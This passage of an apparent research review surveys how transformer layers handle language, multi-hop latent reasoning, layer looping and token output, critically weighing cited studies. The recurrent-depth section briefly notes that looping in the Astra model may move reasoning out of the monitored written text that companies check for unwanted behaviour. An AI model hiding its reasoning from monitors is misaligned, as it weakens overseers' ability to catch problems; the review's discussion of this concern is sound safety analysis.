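Ng concludes from this and the layer-by-layer curves that language identity "has almost vanished" in the middle layers, but the averages don't support this. Sharing a language raises similarity by 0.062, nearly as much as the 0.073 from sharing content. The 0.011 gap is based on one sentence per topic, and each sentence appears in 63 pairs, so the 224 pairs in a single row are far from independent. With eight different topics, the effect of sharing a language could easily be the larger one.

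Ng also does not state which layers the averages cover. If they cover all 64, they include the early and late layers, where language matters most, and so understate the role of content in the middle layers.

The figures are also probably raw similarities, although Ng labels them as centred. Centring means subtracting the average of all 64 vectors before comparing them. Centred vectors sum to zero, so their similarities should average close to zero (about -0.016 if they all have the same length), but the three rows together average 0.844. In an earlier test with four sentences, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng reported similar values (0.920, 0.882 and 0.835) and treated them as raw. Raw similarities are high for almost any pair because all the vectors at a layer have a large component in common.

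The centred curves are better evidence than the averages. In Qwen3.5 27B, pairs with the same content are more similar than pairs in the same language from about layer 10 to layer 45, and the reverse is true near both ends. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B show roughly the same pattern. In a two-dimensional plot, the sentences group by language in the early layers, by topic in the middle layers, and by language again in the late layers. This is good evidence for three phases in newer and larger models, with content affecting similarity more than language in the middle, but it doesn't show that the middle layers lose all information about language.

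Ng's experiment also doesn't rule out a dominant language. Ng argues that the shared space can't be hidden English because Qwen and GLM, which were trained heavily on Chinese, show the same grouping by topic. But sentences would also group by topic in a space close to Chinese, like the one in Baichuan 2. Settling this would require measuring which language the shared space is closest to, which Ng lists as future work.

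The topics are also so different that a model could separate them by vocabulary alone, without distinguishing "interest rates rise" from "interest rates fall". Ng's second experiment is harder in this respect. It expressed 12 formulas, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, in English, in Python with single-letter variables and in the mathematical notation LaTeX. For most of the network, the representations of different formulas in the same format were more alike than those of the same formula in different formats. The reverse was true, by a small margin, only between about layers 27 and 33. The middle layers therefore still represent format, though less strongly than the layers at either end.

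Ng connects the shared space with other experiments in which repeating middle layers improved a model, but similarity alone can't establish that connection. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model relies on the features that two of its computations share, in a setting other than translation. It compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after written reasoning. Removing the shared features had a large effect on the answer only 8% more often in high-overlap cases than on average.

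### Neurons that serve many languages

Another approach is to ask which neurons a model needs for each language. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that are consistently active when a model processes a given language. The paper calls a neuron shared if it is active for all the languages studied and exclusive if it is active for only one.

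In successive generations of models, shared neurons made up a growing proportion of these neurons, and removing the shared ones did more damage, while exclusive neurons became less important. Disabling a very small set of shared parameters severely damaged performance in every language. The growing role of shared neurons may explain why studies of Llama 2 find so much English and studies of newer models find less.

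Chen and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as the basis of abstract thought. The ablation is weaker evidence for this interpretation than for the claim that languages share neurons, because a neuron could be essential in every language for reasons unrelated to concepts, such as keeping the residual stream's values in a normal range.

*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) finds that neurons tied to particular languages are most common in the early layers, nearly absent from the middle layers, where general neurons dominate, and common again later. The study splits the output stage in two, for four stages in total, because the number of neurons specific to one language peaks and then declines near the end. The near absence of language neurons from the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the steady number that Zhao and colleagues found in Mistral's MLPs.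 The studies used different models and different criteria for calling a neuron language-specific, and either difference might explain the discrepancy.

### Shared concepts, unequal performance

Models still work better in some languages than in others. Wendler and colleagues note that Llama 2 and its contemporaries do better in English, and gaps remain large for languages with little training text. But Chen and colleagues cite results in which other languages surpass English on specific tasks, and they see these results as a reason to doubt that models think in English.

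The middle layers could share one representation and still leave a large gap between languages if the difficulty lies in converting text into or out of that representation. Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Positional Cognitive Specialization*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 machine-translated instructions in Javanese and Sundanese, two languages it handled poorly, updating only some of its 32 layers at a time.

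Translating individual words into Javanese required training the model's last layers. Training the last ten gave high accuracy, while training the first ten gave no improvement. Translating from Javanese required training the first layers. Training only the four layers at each end, along with the embedding and unembedding, came within 2 to 3% of training the whole model, and results got worse as the trained layers moved towards the middle.

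The existing middle layers evidently worked well enough for a new language, as the idea of a shared space predicts. But Salim and colleagues compared the results with full training on the same modest data, not with the model's performance in English, so the middle layers could still be limiting what it can do in Javanese. They also tested mainly translation, sentiment and basic comprehension. They left out the higher school grades in one benchmark because those questions tend to require knowledge of local culture, which translated instructions would not teach.

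A single shared representation is most likely to fall short on such knowledge. In MIT's article *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), Wu says that models should share as much as possible across languages but may also need some language-specific processing. Nearly all the experiments here used words and sentences that translate easily, like "book", "lemon" and a description of photosynthesis. Ng suggests testing concepts that don't, such as the German *Schadenfreude* and the Japanese *wabi-sabi*.

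## How many reasoning steps fit in the middle layers?

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas the bridge because it is the answer to the first hop and the starting point of the second. A model that must answer immediately has only one forward pass, so it has to find Texas early enough for a later layer to look up the capital.

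### From Dallas to Austin

The model might also skip Texas, since "Dallas" and "Austin" appear together in many texts and training could have linked them directly. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the feature-tracing method from their study of opposites. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin", along with a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the state to work out the capital, though the direct path may also contribute.

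In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 two-hop questions to test how general this is across six Llama and Pythia models. In one question, about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono is the answer. To exclude shortcuts, they deleted part of each question and dropped any that a model could still answer. For example, a model that answers "Yoko Ono" when asked for the spouse of "Imagine" may not need to identify Lennon.

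They then used Patchscopes to look for the layer at which each person first appears. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. The table gives the average layers for Llama 2 13B, a 40-layer model, on questions it answered correctly.

| Event | Token | Average layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes first decodes the bridge | End of the first hop ("Imagine") | 7.7 |
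| Critical information first passes to the last token | Last token ("is") | 15.5 |
| Patchscopes first decodes the answer | Last token | 16.9 |
| An MLP update first ranks the predicted token highest | Last token | 33.1 |

Two successive lookups would produce this order. It also agrees with the J-lens experiments on Claude, where swapping a hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, and removing the J-space nearly eliminated multi-hop accuracy. The 16 layers between finding the answer and strongly promoting its token suggest that much of the remaining depth is used for output.

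However, the averages come from different sets of questions. Patchscopes decoded the bridge in only 49% of these cases and the answer in 71%. Where it didn't decode the bridge, it may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer some other way.

### Arriving too late

Models often fail a two-hop question even though they answer each hop correctly by itself. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first answer sometimes arrives after the layers that could have used it. Suppose the first answer is Texas and the second hop asks for its capital. If the model can turn a state into its capital only in layers 10 to 20, but Texas doesn't reach the last token until layer 22, then the layers that hold the fact about Austin have already run.

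They tested this with back-patching, which takes a token's vector from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer for the same token. In effect, the token goes through the layers in between a second time. For between 32 and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

This way of counting is generous, because a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of later and earlier layers, and a question counts as fixed if any pair works. Some successes may be luck, and nobody could choose the right pair without already knowing the answer. The experiment shows that a second pass can fix many questions, but not how often it would in practice.

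The timing data also only partly support the idea that models fail mainly because the bridge appears too late. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions, compared with 8.9 in successful ones. But in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failed questions. Late arrival probably explains some failures, but there must be other causes too. Facts learned in fine-tuning are even harder to combine, since models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) failed to compose two of them.

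### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so if each step depends on the one before, a model with L layers can perform at most about L steps in one forward pass. The practical limit is much lower, because a lookup can take several layers and the input and output stages also use layers.

A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit. Attention in layer 20 can read from any earlier position, but only what the first 19 layers have written there. So a chain of computation can pass through at most L layers before the model produces a token.

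Ordinary transformers also can't reuse a layer within a pass the way a program can call the same lookup function twice. A transformer that needs the same kind of fact at two depths has to store it in a form that layers at both depths can use. An intermediate answer can therefore arrive too late, even when many layers remain, if the layers that look up the next fact have already run.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gets around both problems. If the model writes "Texas", that token enters the embedding on the next pass, and every layer can use it. The lookup from Texas to Austin can then happen at its usual depth. After n written tokens, the longest possible computation passes through roughly (n + 1) × L layers.

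*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes both benefits and drawbacks of writing out reasoning steps. Training on written steps teaches the model what the intermediate results should be, and reducing each result to a token removes some noise. But a token carries far less information than a vector. A model may also fail to write down steps that its training text usually omits, such as the arithmetic behind a result in a scientific paper.

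### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by building on its own intermediate results, harder problems should depend more on its later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the computation at later tokens. They combined these effects into a depth score, which is like Tenney and colleagues' expected layer but weights each layer by the effect of skipping it. A higher score means that a problem relies more on later layers.

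It did not rise with the number of hops in a set of multi-hop questions, or with difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model affected the prediction at the current token but barely affected computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers near the very top. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token distribution and doesn't produce results for further reasoning.

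They also tested what a deeper model does with its extra layers by fitting linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. If it had added entirely new steps, some of its layers should have had no good match in the smaller model.

These findings are compatible with the ordered two-hop route in *Hopping Too Late*, despite appearing to conflict with it. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues first decoded the bridge at layer 27.1 on average and the answer at layer 30.7, both in the first half of its 80 layers. The average layer for the answer was not much past the midpoint in any of their six models. A model can therefore take two steps in order and still use its second half to refine the output.

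The depth scores are weaker evidence about reasoning than they appear. MATH answers are worked solutions, so a harder problem may need more written steps without any single step requiring more depth. The multi-hop questions avoid this issue, but the researchers used only 20 random examples per level. Also, if the model couldn't answer the harder questions, there may have been no deeper computation to detect.

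Training can lead a model to use more layers for later steps, as it did when Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on mathematics had little such effect in most examples, so patterns of layer use learned in pretraining may be hard to change.

### How many hops can newer models manage?

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The dataset combines facts that rarely occur together, and guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

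| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, Gemini would have scored about 19%. Running out of usable layers would explain the sharper drop, though the four-hop questions may also contain harder facts. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but the service may not always have returned the reasoning Gemini used.

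A further result suggests that the number of layers isn't the only limit. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of the possible facts for each hop, so it could match text in the prompt instead of recalling facts. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model solved two- and three-hop problems perfectly and four-hop problems more than 75% of the time. Chaining facts from memory is evidently harder than chaining them from the prompt. This fits the idea that lookups happen too late, because attention heads at many depths can read a table, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in certain layers.

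When the prompt ended with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. (The table above uses the higher figures for Gemini and Opus 4.) The filler adds positions at which the model can compute in parallel, so it may be making several attempts at a lookup or preparing several possible bridges at once. The numbers can't carry intermediate results as written reasoning does, because the experimenter chooses them in advance. They also don't increase the number of layers a computation can pass through in sequence.

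GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do considerably more. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. The service reported no reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts form a series of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the model starts from Belgrade and has to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three add more steps before these.

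| Starting point | Extra steps before Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | None | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | Find the capital farthest downstream | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | Find the longest river, then the capital | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | Find the city, the river, then the capital | 20% | 0% |

Adding the easy step of Einstein's birthplace cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, although Astra can surely give that fact when asked for it alone. This is good evidence that the length of the chain itself matters. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are uncommon, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and these four prompts are among those Subramani found most instructive.

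Astra also handled a lookup task of up to ten hops with perfect accuracy in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). The study mainly estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without written steps. This length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would score zero on ten imaginary harder benchmarks, which the researchers added because it scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 real ones. On the short-answer benchmarks, this assumption reduced the estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes.

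### Running the middle layers twice

If a model runs short of usable layers, one remedy is to run some of them again. David Noel Ng did this without training or changing any weights, as described in *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026). To repeat layers 30 to 34 of a 64-layer model, for example, Ng runs the model normally through layer 34, sends the result back into layer 30, runs the five layers again and then continues with layer 35. Ng reports that a version of Qwen2 72B with seven repeated middle layers reached first place on a public leaderboard.

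Ng later searched for the best layers to repeat in Qwen3.5 27B, scoring thousands of arrangements on 16 maths questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Ng then tested 397 finalists on 120 maths questions and 139 scenarios. Four arrangements gave the best trade-off between size and performance, each repeating a block of neighbouring layers near the middle.

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Change in maths score | Change in EQ score |
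|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

The maths gains are small, and much smaller than in the search, where repeating layers 24 to 34 raised the maths score by 0.120. The search tested thousands of arrangements on 16 questions, so some will have scored well by luck. The larger test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Ng used that test to choose the final four.

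The table also shows that repeating layer 33 alone in Qwen3.5 27B gave 87% of the combined gain from repeating eight layers, so most of the gain doesn't require repeating a long block as a unit. This undermines an early interpretation of the method. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), Ng wrote that repeating a single layer does nothing and that only blocks of about seven layers work, and took this to mean that training produces circuits that must run whole.

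Repeating layers outside the middle can also help. On Ng's small set of maths questions, running layer 10 three times raised the score by 0.077. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar found in *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (2025) that duplicating the attention part of the initial layers once or twice often improved performance on language tasks.

A hobbyist's replication, *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, found a more dramatic effect. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral raised its score on logical deduction from 0.22 to 0.76, and on GSM8K from 0.48 to 0.64. With 50 questions per test, the GSM8K gain could partly be noise, but the deduction gain is too large for noise to explain. However, the original score of 0.22 is surprisingly low for a model of this size, so repeating the layers might have fixed how the model gave its answers rather than improved its logic.

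Ng argues that the middle layers tolerate repetition because they work in a format-independent space, where a block's output resembles its input closely enough for the block to process it again. This is plausible and explains why repeating layers near either end usually does harm. But compatible inputs and outputs don't show that a block reasons, because every transformer layer adds an update to a shared stream, which already makes them somewhat compatible.

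Repeating a layer can improve a model's score without adding a reasoning step. Suppose each pass through a layer moves the right answer's logit halfway to 4. Starting from 0, the logit reaches 2 after one pass and 3 after two. The second pass makes the right answer more likely to beat its competitors, but it only strengthens a conclusion the model had already reached. Similarly, Lad and colleagues found that repeating late layers made the output distribution sharper.

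Questions that differ only in their number of hops would provide better evidence. If a repeated block performs another step, it should help most on chains that are one hop too long for the original model, and researchers should be able to find the new intermediate result after the second pass. Back-patching comes closer to this test because it starts from questions whose separate hops the model can already answer. Ng's maths questions ask for products, square roots and cube roots, so a better numerical estimate could raise the score without another step.

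### Models trained to repeat their layers

Training a model to loop from the start avoids the mismatch that arises when a finished model suddenly receives its own output again. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built such a model in 2025, with 3.5 billion parameters. An input block reads the prompt once, a core block runs repeatedly, and an output block produces the prediction:

`s_(i+1) = R(e, s_i)`

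Here e is the input block's output, R is the core and `s_i` is the vector after i loops. The core receives e again on every loop, so it always has access to the original input. For instance, with two layers at each end and four in the core, 32 loops would give a depth of 132 layers using the weights of only eight. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) explains that Geiping and colleagues mostly trained their model with far fewer than 64 loops, but that it can use 64 effectively when answering.

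This design follows the three stages quite closely, with separate weights for input and output and a shared core for the work in between. That doesn't prove that ordinary transformers divide their work in the same place, since the designers imposed this division. *Encode, Think, Decode* (2025) applies the idea to existing models by training them further to repeat a small group of layers.

Looping could also solve the problem of intermediate results arriving too late for the layers that need them. Facts stored in the core become available again on every loop, so the model can retrieve Texas at the end of one loop and use it to find Austin on the next. The best controlled evidence in this direction comes from MoEUT, a transformer that shares weights between layers. Csordás and colleagues trained it and a standard transformer, each with 244 million parameters, on mathematics, then tested both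 on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| Training method | MoEUT | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the question and the answer | 36% | 41% |
| Predict only the answer | 63% | 48% |

Sharing weights helped only when the model didn't also have to predict the question. Csordás and colleagues had wondered whether the architecture or the training objective keeps models from using their depth. Both matter on this test, and a model that can loop won't necessarily learn to use that ability well.

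Astra may be the first widely used model of this kind. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it uses recurrent depth, but OpenAI researchers say they limited the technique so that its reasoning stays readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Safety researchers worry because looping moves some reasoning out of the text that companies monitor for signs of unwanted behaviour. Raschka notes that adding ordinary layers has the same effect. However, a developer may be able to increase the number of loops after training, but not the number of ordinary layers.

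If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, depth alone seems unlikely to explain the large improvement in hidden reasoning. Subramani suggests that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts from the same layers. That would fit the failures in *Hopping Too Late*, but it is only a hypothesis. Astra differs from earlier models in many ways besides looping, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability. Running the same model on the same questions with different numbers of loops would distinguish between the two explanations.

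### Passing on vectors instead of words

Continuous thoughts are another way to extend reasoning without writing it down. In Coconut, a training method from 2024, the model skips the unembedding and uses its last hidden vector as the input at the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go. The model can do this several times before it returns to writing text.

The four ways of adding steps differ in what they pass back and where it goes.

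| Method | What the model passes back | Where it re-enters | Special training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A token | Embedding, next position | Not strictly necessary |
| Continuous thoughts | The last hidden vector | First layer, next position | Yes |
| Recurrent depth | The core's output | Start of the core, same position | Yes |
| Repeating a finished model's layers | A middle block's output | Start of that block, same position | No |

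A continuous thought gives the model another pass through all its layers, as a written token does, but it can also keep several possibilities open. The toy model's final vector, (2, 1), gives Paris a probability of 0.72 and Rome 0.27. If the model writes "Paris", the next pass receives no information about Rome, but if it passes on (2, 1) instead, both possibilities remain.

Coconut needs training because a final-layer vector is suited to the unembedding, not the first layer. Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices wouldn't remove this mismatch, since a vector that predicts "Paris" need not resemble the embedding of "Paris". The method also gives up two of the advantages that Csordás and colleagues see in written steps: discrete tokens, which remove small errors, and readable text for checking each intermediate result.

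A higher score with continuous thoughts does not by itself show that the vectors contain reasoning, because filler tokens can also raise scores. Gemini improved when its prompt ended with filler numbers, and in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, 500 counting tokens raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points. A fair comparison would give another model the same number of filler positions. Researchers could then swap the continuous thought for one from a different problem, as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, and check whether the final answer changes to match.

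## How do the last layers produce the next token?

Suppose the middle layers have computed Paris as the answer to "The capital of France is". The output stage, whose last part the J-lens study calls the motor layers, must then turn that concept into a specific token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word often has four tokens in the vocabulary, with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. After "is", only the capitalised "Paris" with a leading space fits. The token must also be in the right language. For a long word, the right token is often the first piece, such as "phot" for photosynthesis, and the model generates the rest on later passes.

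### Neurons that raise and lower tokens

When an MLP neuron is active, it adds its output weights w to the stream, multiplied by its activation a. Since multiplication by the unembedding is linear, the neuron's direct effect on the logits, ignoring layer norm, is

`change in logits = a × U w`

In the toy model, a neuron with output weights (0.5, 0.5) adds 0.5 to the logits of Paris and Rome and subtracts 0.5 from that of cat. It therefore widens both cities' lead over cat without changing Paris's lead over Rome.

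In a real model, `U w` has tens of thousands of entries, one per token. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of the distribution of these entries. High kurtosis again means a few tokens stand out, and skew shows whether the neuron mostly raises or lowers them.

| Type | Shape of `U w` | Example in GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
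| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens containing an open parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

The partition neuron favours the version of "Paris" with a leading space and would do the same for any other city. The late shift from prediction to suppression neurons appeared in all five GPT-2 Medium models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, each trained from different random starting weights. Pythia models showed largely the same shift, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

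Some neurons raise the scores of years, and others lower them. The suppression neurons are much more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and so correct prediction neurons that raise the scores too much. If the two kinds of neuron make partly independent errors, their sum gives a better estimate than either alone. Consistent with this account, the best single-neuron probes in the test by Lad and colleagues on words ending in "-ing" used suppression neurons. But both findings are correlations. A more direct test would remove the year-suppressing neurons and check whether the model starts to predict years too often.

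Suppression also occurs well before the output stage. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of Meta models with up to 66 billion parameters. They used `U w` to examine both the tokens a neuron promotes and those it suppresses, while earlier researchers had looked only at the promoted ones. Many neurons in the first half of the network respond to just a few tokens, usually variants of one word. One in layer 5 of the largest model detects "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". More than 80% of these detectors suppress the tokens that activate them.

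The model therefore seems to start replacing the current token with candidates for the next one quite early. However, this interpretation of early neurons, like the logit lens, does not account for later layers.

### Do the late layers only translate?

If the late layers only put a finished answer into words, they would never change which answer wins. An attention head near the end of GPT-2 Small does change it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied this head, which is in the second-to-last of the model's 12 layers. Given "All's fair in love and", the model first tends to repeat "love". Then three things happen:

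1. Earlier layers raise the score of "love", a token that already appears in the prompt.
2. The head's query at "and" reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Suppose "love" has a logit of 2 and "war" has a logit of 1.5, and the head subtracts 1 from the logit for "love". "War" now has the higher logit, 1.5 compared with 1, so the model's answer changes from "love" to "war".

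Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For about 85% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For about 96%, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these two operations, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained. This is unusually thorough evidence for the function of a single component, although it doesn't explain when the head acts or how strongly.

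Copy suppression is a limited kind of revision. The head can lower the score of "love", but another component must already have given "war" a high score. The head applies a general rule against repetition and doesn't work through the problem again. The best evidence that late layers revise answers therefore concerns a choice among existing candidates in a small model from 2019. It doesn't show that the late layers of larger models can correct a mistake in reasoning.

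The head also contributes to self-repair after an ablation. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and GPT-2 Small has to supply "John". Three heads produce most of this prediction by copying the name. When researchers ablate them, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so they lower John's score less. This change in two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

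### Changing confidence without changing the answer

Gurnee and colleagues also found that one neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium has very large output weights but almost no direct effect on any logit. Training penalises large weights, so this neuron probably does something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how such "entropy neurons" work.

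An entropy neuron writes in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. This lengthens the final vector, and layer norm then scales the whole vector down, which shrinks every logit. We can show this in the toy model by adding a third dimension, where every row of U has a zero, and a simplified layer norm that rescales each vector to length √5. The vector (2, 1, 0) already has that length, so its logits stay the same. If an entropy neuron adds √15 in the third dimension, the vector becomes twice as long and layer norm halves it.

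| Token | Original logit | Original probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| cat | -2 | 0.01 | -1 | 0.08 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probability is spread more evenly among them. The output stays the same if the model always writes its most probable token, but if it samples, the chance of writing something other than Paris rises from 28% to 43%.

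To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, once letting layer norm's scale adjust and once holding it constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B. The method used to find prediction neurons would miss entropy neurons, because their `U w` is close to zero.

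Entropy neurons can reduce the loss when a model makes a confident mistake. In one passage, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicts with high confidence that "otherapy" will follow "Mes". An active entropy neuron spreads the probability more widely, which prevents a spike in the loss. When the model's prediction is correct, the same neuron slightly increases the loss. Its effect is especially large in repeated text, where certain attention heads detect the repetition and predict that it will continue. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level during the second copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

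They also identified token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. These frequencies are a reasonable fallback when the context gives few clues. In Pythia 410M, one such neuron brings the prediction closer to these frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This suggests that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than they occur.

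### Planning the end of a line

The output stage produces one token per pass, but that token can serve a goal several words ahead. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end of the line.

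*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that suppressing these features made the line end with "a powerful habit" instead. When the Anthropic team added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the matching word in 70% of cases. The features also influenced the words before the rhyme. For example, they helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

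When Claude writes "like", "rabbit" is active but would be the wrong output. The model has to use the rhyme to choose the words that come before it, without outputting it too early. This is another reason to doubt that the last layers only translate the model's current concepts into tokens.

Choosing between "A" and "An" can require looking ahead, because the choice depends on whether the next word begins with a vowel. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the research, gives the example of asking Claude what to call someone who studies the stars. According to the discussion, Claude identifies "astronomer" first and then uses it to choose "An".

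Other models plan less, or in a different place. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* counts a model as planning only if it represents a future token and this representation affects the tokens leading up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes positions where a probe can decode the rhyme from positions where replacing the internal vector redirects the output towards a different rhyme.

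*What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It also tends to be active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the rhyme is already complete. Steering at the first line break can change the rhyme. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

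The models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) began the second line with little planning. In the larger ones, features that detect the approaching end of the line activated partway through and made the model attend back to the end of the first line, which supplied the rhyme. This is closer to what the Anthropic researchers had originally expected of Claude. The transformer design evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to plan a whole line.

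### How much can one matrix express?

The model has to express the result of its layers' computation through the unembedding. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that this limits the distributions a model can produce. The argument uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. Let d be the number of entries in the final vector.

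1. Stack the final vectors for all possible contexts as the rows of a matrix H. The logits for every context and token are then `H U^T`.
2. Each vector has only d numbers, so this matrix of logits has rank at most d.
3. Softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one.
4. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are.

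Suppose a model has d = 1 and the rows of U for Paris, Rome and cat are 1, 0 and -1. A final vector h then gives them logits of h, 0 and -h. Paris ranks first when h is positive and cat ranks first when h is negative, so no value of h puts Rome first. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and Godey and Artzi (2026) report in *Lost in Backpropagation* that earlier work rarely found such unreachable orderings in them.

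Yang and colleagues suspected that natural language has a high rank because small differences in context change which words are likely. After "north", for example, "korea" is likely in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several softmaxes, which isn't subject to the rank limit. In a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, this lowered perplexity on a standard test from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. At the time, vectors usually had only a few hundred dimensions, so the limit was tighter than it is today.

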